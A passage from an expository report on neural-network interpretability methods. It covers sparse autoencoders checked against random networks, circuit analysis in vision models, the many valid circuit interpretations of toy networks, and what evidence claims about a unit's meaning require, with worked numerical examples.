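Some of these scores may reflect the text more than the network. Heap and colleagues checked this by randomising the network's weights, as researchers had done to check saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

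The scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially for the larger models. The researchers also included a control in which each word received a new random vector every time it occurred. Scores in this control fell to about chance, so the procedure doesn't give every set of features a high score.

A random network can have features with accurate names because it preserves much of its input. If the word "dog" always enters as the same list of numbers, it usually produces similar activations in later layers, even when the weights are random. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find a direction for those activations, which "the word 'dog'" correctly describes. A high score for that description therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything, which matters if the feature is used to explain the network's abilities.

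Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores had not shown when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract properties. In random networks, features in every layer tended to respond to only one or a few words. A wide spread doesn't prove that a feature has an abstract meaning, though, because the control had the widest spread of all.

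Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The interpretability score was only slightly higher for the trained network, but two other tests showed a clear difference between the networks. One was sparse probing, which measures how well a single feature predicts a labelled concept, such as the topic of a news story.

The other test measures whether features can remove an unwanted association. The researchers train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it picks up on gender as well as profession. They then switch off the features most closely related to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set:

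score = (accuracy afterwards − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60 to 81 per cent and the best possible is 95 per cent, the score is (81 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 21/35 = 0.6. The features must separate gender from profession to score well, so this is a harder test than predicting a list of passages.

But part of the difference between the networks comes from the activations rather than the SAEs. A probe on the full activations was 94 per cent accurate for the trained network and 84 per cent for the random one. Karvonen and colleagues caution that they designed their tests to compare SAEs on the same network. For this reason, they consider the random network's higher score on another of their tests misleading.

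### Partly random autoencoders

Researchers can also keep the trained network and make the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after testing SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. To make each activation, they added up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct typical number of active features.

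In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. The reconstructions from all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. Yet three of the types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, and another type found only 3 of the 3,200.

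An SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions because many different combinations of directions add up to nearly the same result, as the dog, car and tree do in the small example. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the SAE's features are the ones the network uses. The artificial directions were independent of each other, unlike properties in real text, so the exact percentages may not hold for real text.

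Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions on real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, for which nobody knows the true features. The "frozen decoder" kept its directions fixed at random values and learned only when to use them. The "frozen encoder" had random patterns of activation and learned its directions and thresholds. The "soft-frozen decoder" could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

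The table gives their results for one type of SAE. Causal editing tests whether, for example, changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
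| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best partly random version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general.

The near-ties come from choosing the best random version for each measure. The frozen decoder did well at probing but not at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across three layers of two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in about two thirds of the comparisons on probing and editing.

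The soft-frozen decoder, which came closest on interpretability, is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point would almost never have a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature. But a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and 0.6 to a true feature at the same time, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. This version was also free to learn when each feature should be active, and the interpretability score measures how predictable that activity is.

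The frozen encoder is a better null model for labels, because its activation patterns are random apart from the threshold. About 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7, so a single feature's good score may be due to chance. As a group, however, the frozen encoder's features were much harder to describe than those of the trained SAE, which scored 0.90 on average.

### Measures that detect training

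Klotz, Dantas and colleagues partly answered this question in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026). They compared the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with people's labels for bird photographs, such as "striped belly", and for everyday scenes. The SAEs took the activations of two large vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, as input.

Their matching score resembles the one in Network Dissection but applies to whole images:

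F1 = 2 × (images with both) / (images where the feature is active + images with the label)

It can also combine up to three features for one label, since an SAE may split "striped belly" into a feature for stripes and another for bellies.

Features can match a label because of something that accompanies it in photographs, so Klotz and colleagues added a test with edited images. An image generator changed one property of each picture, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted, and kept everything else as similar as possible. The researchers checked the edits and discarded failures. If the names are right, the features for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off:

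score = (average change for the added property) − (average change for the removed property)

If the "spotted" features switch on in 60 per cent of the pairs and the "solid" features switch off in 50 per cent, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a maximum of 2.

Both measures clearly separated trained SAEs from two controls, an untrained SAE and random activations, and the score for edited images was almost zero for both controls. Several existing measures failed this check, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. So at least some evidence for a name depends on what the SAE has learned. However, an untrained SAE is easier to distinguish from a trained one than the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, which had learned a good deal. The comparison also didn't include a vision model with random weights, so it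 doesn't show whether the measures would detect what the vision model itself had learned.

The edited images also showed that some names only seemed to fit. As one type of SAE was given more features, they matched the bird labels better but responded less reliably when the property itself changed. Some of the better matches were probably to things that merely accompany the property. All the SAEs performed well below a supervised probe using the same labels. Like Network Dissection, these measures can assess only properties that someone has labelled.

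### The most active patch and its cause

People who label SAE features of a vision transformer often mark the image patch where each feature is most active, as in the earlier study of about 6,600 features. But transformers mix information from across the image, so the property that causes the activation may be in a different patch.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) examined this question in CLIP using Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), which estimates how much each image patch contributes to a feature's activation. In one example, a feature was most active on an empty part of the floor, but CaFE attributed the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Han and colleagues report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, and they named it "Despair".

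To check the attributions, they started with a blank image and added patches of the original in order of importance. Adding patches with high attributions restored the feature's activation faster than adding patches where the feature was most active. This is good evidence that the attributions were a better guide than the feature's activity to what caused the activation, although a mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data.

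Han and colleagues then searched the first 100 features in each layer for ones whose most active patches didn't match the attributions. Such features were rare in the first eight layers and most common in layer 22, where they made up about 14 per cent. Marking the most active patch is therefore usually safe, but it can mislead in the later layers, which hold the most abstract features.

Knowing what activates a unit narrows down the possible names but still leaves more than one. "Despair" fits the pills and the frown, but so does "a frowning face near pills". Testing the unit on a picture of someone crying at a funeral would distinguish between the two names, since the picture shows despair without pills.

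### Editing a network through its features

A use claim needs evidence that the feature affects the output. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, looked for such evidence by permanently changing a network's weights. He trained an SAE on one of the last layers of a ResNet-18 trained to sort photographs into ten classes, such as churches and golf balls. For each class, he found the most active features and used feature visualisation and a single-feature version of Grad-CAM to see what they responded to.

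To suppress a feature, SALVE reduces the weights that connect the layer to the class scores:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α·|c_j|)

where c_j is the feature's contribution to unit j and α sets the strength of the edit. The more the feature contributes to a unit, the more of its influence that unit loses. When Flovik suppressed the feature he called "Church", accuracy on churches fell almost to zero and the other classes hardly changed. For a photograph of a golf ball and a church, the network's answer changed from "church" to "golf ball".

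The network's ability to recognise churches therefore depended on the units behind this feature. The evidence for the feature's name is weaker, because Flovik chose the feature for being most active on photographs of churches. A feature that responds to steeples, stained glass or anything else that distinguishes those photographs from the other nine classes could produce the same result.

Flovik named another feature "Tower" after the photographs that activated it, which included churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but barely affected its recognition of churches, perhaps because the network has other ways to recognise them. Suppressing it also slightly improved accuracy on chain saws, which would be hard to predict from the name.

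## Does knowing how the parts combine settle what they mean?

A name such as "Tower" describes a single unit or feature, but a network's behaviour depends on many of them working together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this as the reason for studying circuits. A circuit is a set of units or directions, and the weights between them, that carries out part of the task. Trained networks have a good deal of this structure. It is less clear that the structure shows what the parts represent, although circuits might seem to offer firmer evidence than pictures and names because researchers can read the weights exactly.

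### Circuits in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues traced several circuits in InceptionV1. The simplest detects curves. A unit that responds to curves in one orientation takes input from a more basic curve unit in an earlier layer through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later unit becomes active when short stretches of curve line up to form a longer one. Basic curve units with the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit.

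Olah and colleagues describe a dog-head unit in later layers that is built from units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Two mirrored pathways run through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later units receive positive weights from both pathways and respond to heads facing either way. This surprised the researchers, since the network could have worked with units that respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

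A car unit in the layer mixed4c has positive weights from window units at the top of the area it covers and from wheel units at the bottom. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several units that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs.

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a method that automates part of this work by removing weights until only a sparse subnetwork remains that still reproduces a chosen unit's activations. The method can also isolate the smaller subcircuit behind the unit's response to particular images, and the paper shows how such subcircuits combine in a polysemantic unit. Structure can therefore reveal that a unit needs more than one name, but someone still has to look at the images to work out the names.

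### Clusters in the weights

Researchers choose which circuits to trace by hand, so these examples may not be typical. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured the structure of whole networks using only the weights. They ignored the signs of the weights and divided the units into 12 groups, aiming for strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. Their measure of success, the normalised cut, is lower for a better division:

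n-cut = Σ_i W_i / V_i

Here W_i is the total weight of the connections between group i and the rest of the network. V_i is the sum of the connection weights of each unit in the group, so connections inside the group count twice.

Suppose a network has two groups, each with a total weight of 4 inside it, and a weight of 2 between them. Then V is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 for each group, and the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. With the same total weight, but 2 inside each group and 6 between them, the n-cut would be 1.2.

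Some clustering could arise because a few weights are much larger than the others. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Large networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Some smaller networks were exceptions. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, became more clusterable during training only when the researchers also pruned their weakest connections.

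Clusterability also depended on the task. Some networks were trained to take two handwritten digits side by side and give the last digit of their sum. Others were trained to name a digit from two examples of it. The addition networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, than the naming networks. An addition network can process the two digits separately before combining the results, so this is some evidence that clusters reflect a division of labour.

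### Do the clusters share a function?

The units in a cluster might also have nothing in common except their strong connections. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this by splitting each cluster by layer and comparing each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

They called a group important if switching it off reduced the network's accuracy, and coherent if its units responded to related things. One measure of coherence was how much the loss of accuracy varied between classes. For two others, they used feature visualisation to make a single image that activated the whole group as strongly as possible, then measured how strongly the group responded to it and how confidently the network assigned it to a class.

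For each measure, they converted a group's rank among the random groups into a number p, which is close to 0 for the best rank and close to 1 for the worst. They then combined the n groups in a network:

F = −(1/n) · Σ_i ln p_i

If the clusters were no different from random groups, F would be about 0.98. The table shows the results for VGG-16, trained on ImageNet and clustered by its weights.

| Measure | F |
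|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy when the group is off | 2.54 |
| Unevenness of the loss across classes | 0.49 |
| Response of the group to its synthetic image | 1.72 |
| Confidence about the class of that image | 1.19 |

The clusters were important more often than chance would predict, and single images activated them unusually strongly. They were not tied to particular classes, and on the second measure they did worse than random groups. For confidence about the class, the average cluster scored almost the same as a random group. Hod and colleagues conclude that clusters tend to perform coherent subtasks that aren't specific to a class. Detecting curves would be one such subtask, since many classes involve curves.

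F gives extra weight to the best groups. A group that beats all 19 random ones adds about 3.7 to the sum, while one that ranks in the middle adds 0.7. A minority of groups can therefore produce a high F. In ResNet18, F for importance was 1.42, although the average cluster was no more important than a random group.

The evidence for coherence also comes from synthetic images, which may be quite unlike anything in photographs that excites the group. The method can suggest that the units in a group belong together, but Hod and colleagues acknowledge that it can't identify the subtask. They present it as a way to find groups worth studying.

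### Separate subnetworks for separate steps

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) chose the steps of a task in advance and then looked for them in a network. In one task, the network receives four images, each showing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network has to pick the image that breaks this rule. It might have learned separate tests for "inside" and "contact", or a single template for the combination.

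To test whether a network judges "inside" and "contact" separately, Lepori and colleagues froze its trained weights and searched for a small subset that could judge "inside" while ignoring "contact". If the network has separate tests, this subnetwork should do better on examples that depend on "inside" than on those that depend on "contact", and the rest of the network should show the opposite pattern once the subnetwork is removed. A network with a single template should show no difference in either case. Removing the subnetwork is an important check because the search might have assembled a test for "inside" from weights that the full network never used that way.

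They applied the method to two convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and a small version of BERT, which they tested on grammatical agreement. Many of the networks had separate subnetworks for separate steps, although most did not divide the task perfectly. Language models first trained on general text had this structure more consistently.

Unlike a cluster, each of these subnetworks has a name, which comes from the images Lepori and colleagues generated so that "inside" and "contact" could vary independently. As with TCAV, the name is only as reliable as those images.

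### Learning as a search for programs

Some researchers see these cases as examples of a general rule. They argue that deep learning works because training finds simple programs that explain the data. They use "program" to mean a solution built from small steps, each of which uses only a few inputs.

Part of their argument is that computing an arbitrary function of a million pixels would require an impossible number of units, so the tasks that networks do learn must have some special structure. A division into steps is a natural candidate. They also note that a network large enough to memorise random labels will still learn to classify new images if its training labels are correct, as though training tends to find a simple rule when there is one. Networks with different designs also often develop similar activations when they learn the same task.

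The clearest example is a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that it had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add their angles.

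This argument makes it more plausible that circuits are common, but most of the evidence is indirect. Complete, clean accounts of a circuit are still rare and come mostly from small or unusually simple cases. Supporters reply that a network's program may be hard to see because it isn't organised by single units. They also admit that nobody has defined what a program is when the weights can change gradually from one solution to another, with no clear point where one program becomes the next.

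Even a complete program can leave it unclear what its numbers stand for. A network that adds modulo 12 will turn 7 and 8 into 3. This is correct for hours on a clock, since eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, and for musical notes, which repeat every 12 semitones. The weights could be identical in both cases, and only the source of the numbers shows whether they stand for hours or notes.

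### Where the names of the parts come from

In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divides reverse-engineering a network into two steps. Researchers first have to understand all the neurons correctly, and then the weights that connect them. The value of a weight between two units explains little until researchers know what both units respond to. First-layer weights are an exception, because they apply directly to pixels.

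Olah says the team often used feature visualisations as "variable names" for units. The photographs that activate one unit, 4b:409, suggest that it detects dog heads. Olah asks how we know it isn't a snout detector that covers a large area, or a detector for a fur texture found only on heads. The answer comes from a feature visualisation that shows a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head.

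That is a reasonable basis for a hypothesis, but any mistake in it carries over to the circuit. If 4b:409 were a snout detector, its weights would be the same, and every diagram that included it would wrongly label it a head. Mistakes can also reinforce each other, because the label "dog head" seems more convincing when the unit's inputs are called "eye" and "snout", though those labels rest on the same kind of evidence. At the time of the talk, the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well".

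### Can the wiring confirm the names?

There is a good argument that the weights are independent evidence for the names. Suppose that a layer has 500 units, ten of which have strong positive weights to the car unit. If researchers had assigned the names at random, the chance that the units called "wheel" and "window" were both among those ten would be

(10/500) × (9/499) ≈ 1/2,800

The positions also fit, with wheels below windows. Nobody used the weights to make the photographs or visualisations, so such a close fit would be very unlikely if the names were unrelated to what the units detect.

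Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain units detect curves, and three of those arguments depend on the circuit. The incoming weights form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves. The later units that take input from the curve units respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. When the researchers set the weights by hand according to their account of the procedure, the resulting units behaved much like the originals. This last argument is especially strong, because a seriously mistaken account would probably have produced units that behaved differently.

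But naming errors aren't usually random, because someone misled by photographs tends to choose a property that often appears with the real one. Such errors can fit together as well as the correct names. In pictures of cars, dark discs also appear below bright rectangles. The probability of 1 in 2,800 is evidence against unrelated names, but not against "dark disc". The fit is also weaker evidence if researchers looked at the weights before settling on the names, since they could have chosen names that fit.

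Olah and colleagues suggest a stricter test, predicting what editing the weights will do. When they removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This supports the "right-facing" part of the label, because removing a unit that responded to fur in general would probably not have such a one-sided effect. It doesn't rule out "right-facing snout", which predicts much the same errors.

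### A wheel and a window, or a disc and a rectangle

A small invented circuit shows what the weights leave open. Let p and q be the activations of two units, each between 0 and 1, which feed into a third:

a = max(0, p + q − 1)

The third unit works like a logical AND. Its activation is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when either input is 0. Its weights are both fixed at 1, and its offset is −1.

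Two researchers can agree about every weight, and that one unit computes the AND of two inputs, but disagree about what the units represent. One calls the inputs "wheel" and "window" and the third unit a car detector, while the other calls the inputs "dark disc" and "bright rectangle". Ordinary photographs of cars don't settle which description is right, but other images do.

| Image | Prediction of "wheel and window" | Prediction of "dark disc and bright rectangle" |
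|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | Active | Active |
| Empty beach | Inactive | Inactive |
| Black plate below a sheet of white paper | Inactive | Active |
| Car with white wheels and blacked-out windows | Active | Inactive |

Following the weights further back might help. If the first input unit received strong weights from units for spokes and tyre treads, the label "wheel" would be more likely to be right. But the labels "spoke" and "tread" would need checking in the same way, and so on back to the pixels.

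Together, the weights from the pixels up to the unit determine how it responds to every possible image, including the one with the plate. But they only assign a number to each grid of pixels. To use the number for the plate picture as evidence about whether the unit represents wheels, someone has to choose that picture and know that it doesn't show a wheel.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

In this example the circuit is already known, but in practice researchers have to find it, and there may be more than one candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including

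(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

They found 85 different subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the units as logic gates that matched the activations throughout the subnetwork. The subnetworks had an average of 536 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

A single unit can be read as more than one logic gate because its activation is a number, and someone has to decide which values count as 1. Suppose a unit computes ½A + ½B. Its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, ½ when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if all values above ¼ count as 1, and an AND gate if only values above ¾ do. Méloux and colleagues excluded from their count interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, although swapping them for the inputs and the output turns every AND into an OR.

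They also started with an algorithm and searched for places in the network that matched it. In a perfect match, changing a step of the algorithm had the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Interventions therefore did not single out one explanation either.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

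These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different. Stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving a unit out of the circuit, might also eliminate many of the candidates. Choosing the simplest candidate still left more than one explanation in their experiments. Several working explanations may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but they are a problem for someone who wants to know whether a unit represents "A or B" or "A and B".

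*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the choice of circuit matters in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model's task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence, for example by completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Methods for finding circuits require many decisions, such as how to switch off a component and how to score the result. Mahale varied seven of these, using only options from published implementations, and translated each circuit into a standard statement of how many components it had and whether they were mainly in early, middle or late layers.

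Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Pairs of these combinations led to different statements 73 per cent of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. The most common statement, at 41 per cent, was that many components in early layers were responsible for the behaviour. The next, at 28 per cent, was that a few components in late layers were responsible. When circuit size was held constant and left out of the statement, pairs still differed on the layers 27 per cent of the time.

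Among circuits of the same size, statements differed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits, so the circuits weren't arbitrary. According to Mahale, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different structures can implement the same computation, which would be a more reassuring explanation for the differences. But in Mahale's study the circuits also behaved differently, with agreement barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement).

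The study covers one model and one task, and its findings are about location and size, not what any component represents. People can agree on the value of every weight in a network and still disagree about which weights are responsible for a behaviour. Structural claims about which weights are responsible depend on the method, even before anyone tries to interpret the parts.

### A chip with known wiring

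Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip whose wiring and purpose are both fully known. It was used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections of all 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running games. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the simulated chip to test whether those methods would reveal how it works.

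The researchers removed one transistor at a time from the chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, which happened to be essential for that game but not the others, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of a few transistors also varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of them directly controlled it.

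These tests have close counterparts in neural network research. A transistor that only one game needs resembles a unit whose removal affects only one class, and the brightness test resembles naming a unit by what activates it. The comparison has limits, because training may produce units with clearer meanings than single transistors have, as the curve units in InceptionV1 suggest. The experiment was also narrow, since Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game. They note that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

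Engineers understand this chip, and they explain it in terms of parts such as registers, which store numbers, and adders, which add them. A group of transistors counts as an adder because its high and low voltages stand for binary digits. Jonas and Kording think researchers might be able to find the adder if they already understood binary encoding and could control that part's inputs and outputs.

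## What evidence does a claim about meaning need?

The labels "adder" for a group of transistors and "dog head" for a unit are both hypotheses that go beyond describing the wiring. The more someone claims by using such a label, the more evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit carries information about dog heads | Its activation predicts dog heads in new images, and does so better than units in a null model | Units in networks with random weights predict them just as well |
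| The network uses the information | Changing the activation has a specific effect that researchers predicted in advance | Nothing changes, or performance on every class falls equally |
| The unit stands for dog heads | Its responses to images on which "dog head" and rival labels disagree | It responds to fur without a head |

### Hypotheses that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition. A striking picture can give people a strong sense of understanding even if it is inaccurate. They asked researchers to use pictures to generate hypotheses, and to state each one so that an experiment could refute it.

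They show how to do this by rewriting one claim several times. The first version, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, can't be proved false because "foundation" is too vague. A better version is that such neurons exist. This could be false, but finding a few of them would show little, since they might arise by chance or do nothing. The next version is that switching them off will lower the network's accuracy.

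A claim about meaning is strongest when it specifies a feature, the images whose classification it should affect, and a rival hypothesis. For example, if a network relies on single units to detect curves, switching those units off should reduce accuracy on round objects, and the most selective units should matter most. If it relies on a direction across many units, removing that direction should reduce accuracy more than removing single units.

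This is a demanding test of how the network uses the units, but it doesn't show that "curve" is the right label for them, because units that respond to the shading on round objects could produce the same pattern of errors.

An intervention can give better evidence for the label when the property is visible in the output. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study of image-generating networks as a model of good practice. In that study, changing certain sets of units controlled whether windows or people appeared. Anyone can check whether the picture has gained a window, whereas a fall in accuracy on round objects has many possible causes.

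### Levels of causal evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank claims on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case.

Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism or that the intervention will work on new kinds of prompt. A counterfactual claim is about a single prompt,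 for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a request it had answered.

Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 per cent used wording that could imply more than the method supported. Some papers said that a model "encodes" a property when the only evidence came from a trained probe, and others referred to "the circuit" when the experiments had shown only that one set of parts affected the output. The count is rough because language models did most of the classification and a claim with "may" in it counted as much as one without. Leaving out 12 cases that rested only on conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47 per cent. The study did not test whether the papers' findings were correct.

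The ladder fits claims about information and use better than claims about meaning. Joshi and colleagues put the word "represents" on the highest rung. But even if we knew, for every photograph, exactly how the output would have differed without a certain unit, we still wouldn't know whether the unit responds to dogs' heads or to their fur. That is a question of identifiability, which they treat as a separate requirement. Evidence for a claim about meaning has to exclude the competing answers, and if it can't, it supports only the answers that remain.

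### An invented dog-head unit

Suppose a researcher notices that a unit's top photographs show dogs, and tests the unit on 10,000 new images, 500 of which show a dog's head. The unit counts as firing when its activation passes a threshold fixed in advance. It fires on 1,000 images, 300 of which show dog heads. The 20 images that activate it most all show dogs.

precision = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

recall = 300 / 500 = 60%

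enrichment = 30% / 5% = 6

The enrichment supports an information claim. If the unit's firing were unrelated to dog heads, about 50 of the 1,000 images would show one, give or take about a dozen. By the information formula at the start of the report, knowing whether the unit fires reduces the uncertainty about dog heads from 0.29 bits to 0.23, or by about a fifth.

The unit's low precision counts against calling it a dog-head detector, because 70 per cent of the images it fires on show no dog head. It also misses 200 of the 500 heads, a recall of 60 per cent. Both figures depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would probably raise precision and lower recall.

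The top 20 images are only 2 per cent of those the unit fires on. Even if all 20 show dog heads, the precision among the other 980 is 29 per cent. Someone who saw only the top images would expect a precision close to 100 per cent. Those images therefore support only the narrow claim that a very high activation is a good sign of a dog.

### Dead salmon and random networks

Beating chance is not enough evidence if a network that has learned nothing would also beat it. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Among 1,000 tests on noise, about 50 will pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

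*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with the language model BERT. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged each sentence's activations. Although this network had not been trained on anything, several patterns of activation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

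The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretation can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on chance, such as the choice of random seed or a missing correction for many tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** For example, researchers show that a probe can decode a property and report that the network computes it.

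The demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch between evidence and claim. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. Random layers preserve much of their input, and some words are more common in positive reviews, so the layers' outputs do contain information about sentiment. But the probe's success doesn't show that the network learned to extract it.

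To test that claim, the paper applies the same method to B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

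The choice of null model determines what a result means. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M. The null models kept the trained input layer, which turns words into numbers, and randomised everything after it. The input layer alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. With random later layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the end, and the trained model's last layers did clearly better. This comparison isolates what the later layers contribute. A network with every weight randomised would have tested whether training contributed anything.

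The researcher with the dog-head unit could run the test on 20 random networks. Since they picked the unit out of many in the trained network, they also have to search each random network for its best dog-head unit. If those units' enrichments lie between 1.5 and 3, none reaches 6, so p = 1/21, just under 0.05. If one reaches 6, p = 2/21, almost 0.10. The trained unit's activation would carry the same information in either case, but in the second there would be little reason to credit that information to training.

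### Switching the unit off

A claim that the network uses a unit needs an intervention. Suppose the network in the invented example correctly classifies 80 per cent of dog photographs and 76 per cent of other photographs. The researcher predicts that switching the unit off will mainly affect accuracy on dog photographs. As a control, they also switch off another unit in the same layer. This unit fires about as often and as strongly and has similar outgoing weights, but does not respond preferentially to dogs.

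| | Accuracy on dogs | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 80% | 76% |
| Dog-head unit off | 68% | 75% |
| Control unit off | 79% | 74% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends both kinds of comparison, with random parts of the same size and with behaviours that the intervention shouldn't affect. It defines specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested. This is 12/(12 + 1) = 0.92 for the dog-head unit and 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33 for the control unit. Its necessity score is the share of performance lost, which is 1 − 68/80 = 0.15 for the dog-head unit.

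These results are good evidence that the network uses the unit to classify dogs, but they don't show that it uses information about heads. A sharper prediction, in the spirit of Leavitt and Morcos, would be that accuracy falls only on photographs where the head is visible. If accuracy fell just as much on dogs photographed from behind, that would count against the "dog head" interpretation.

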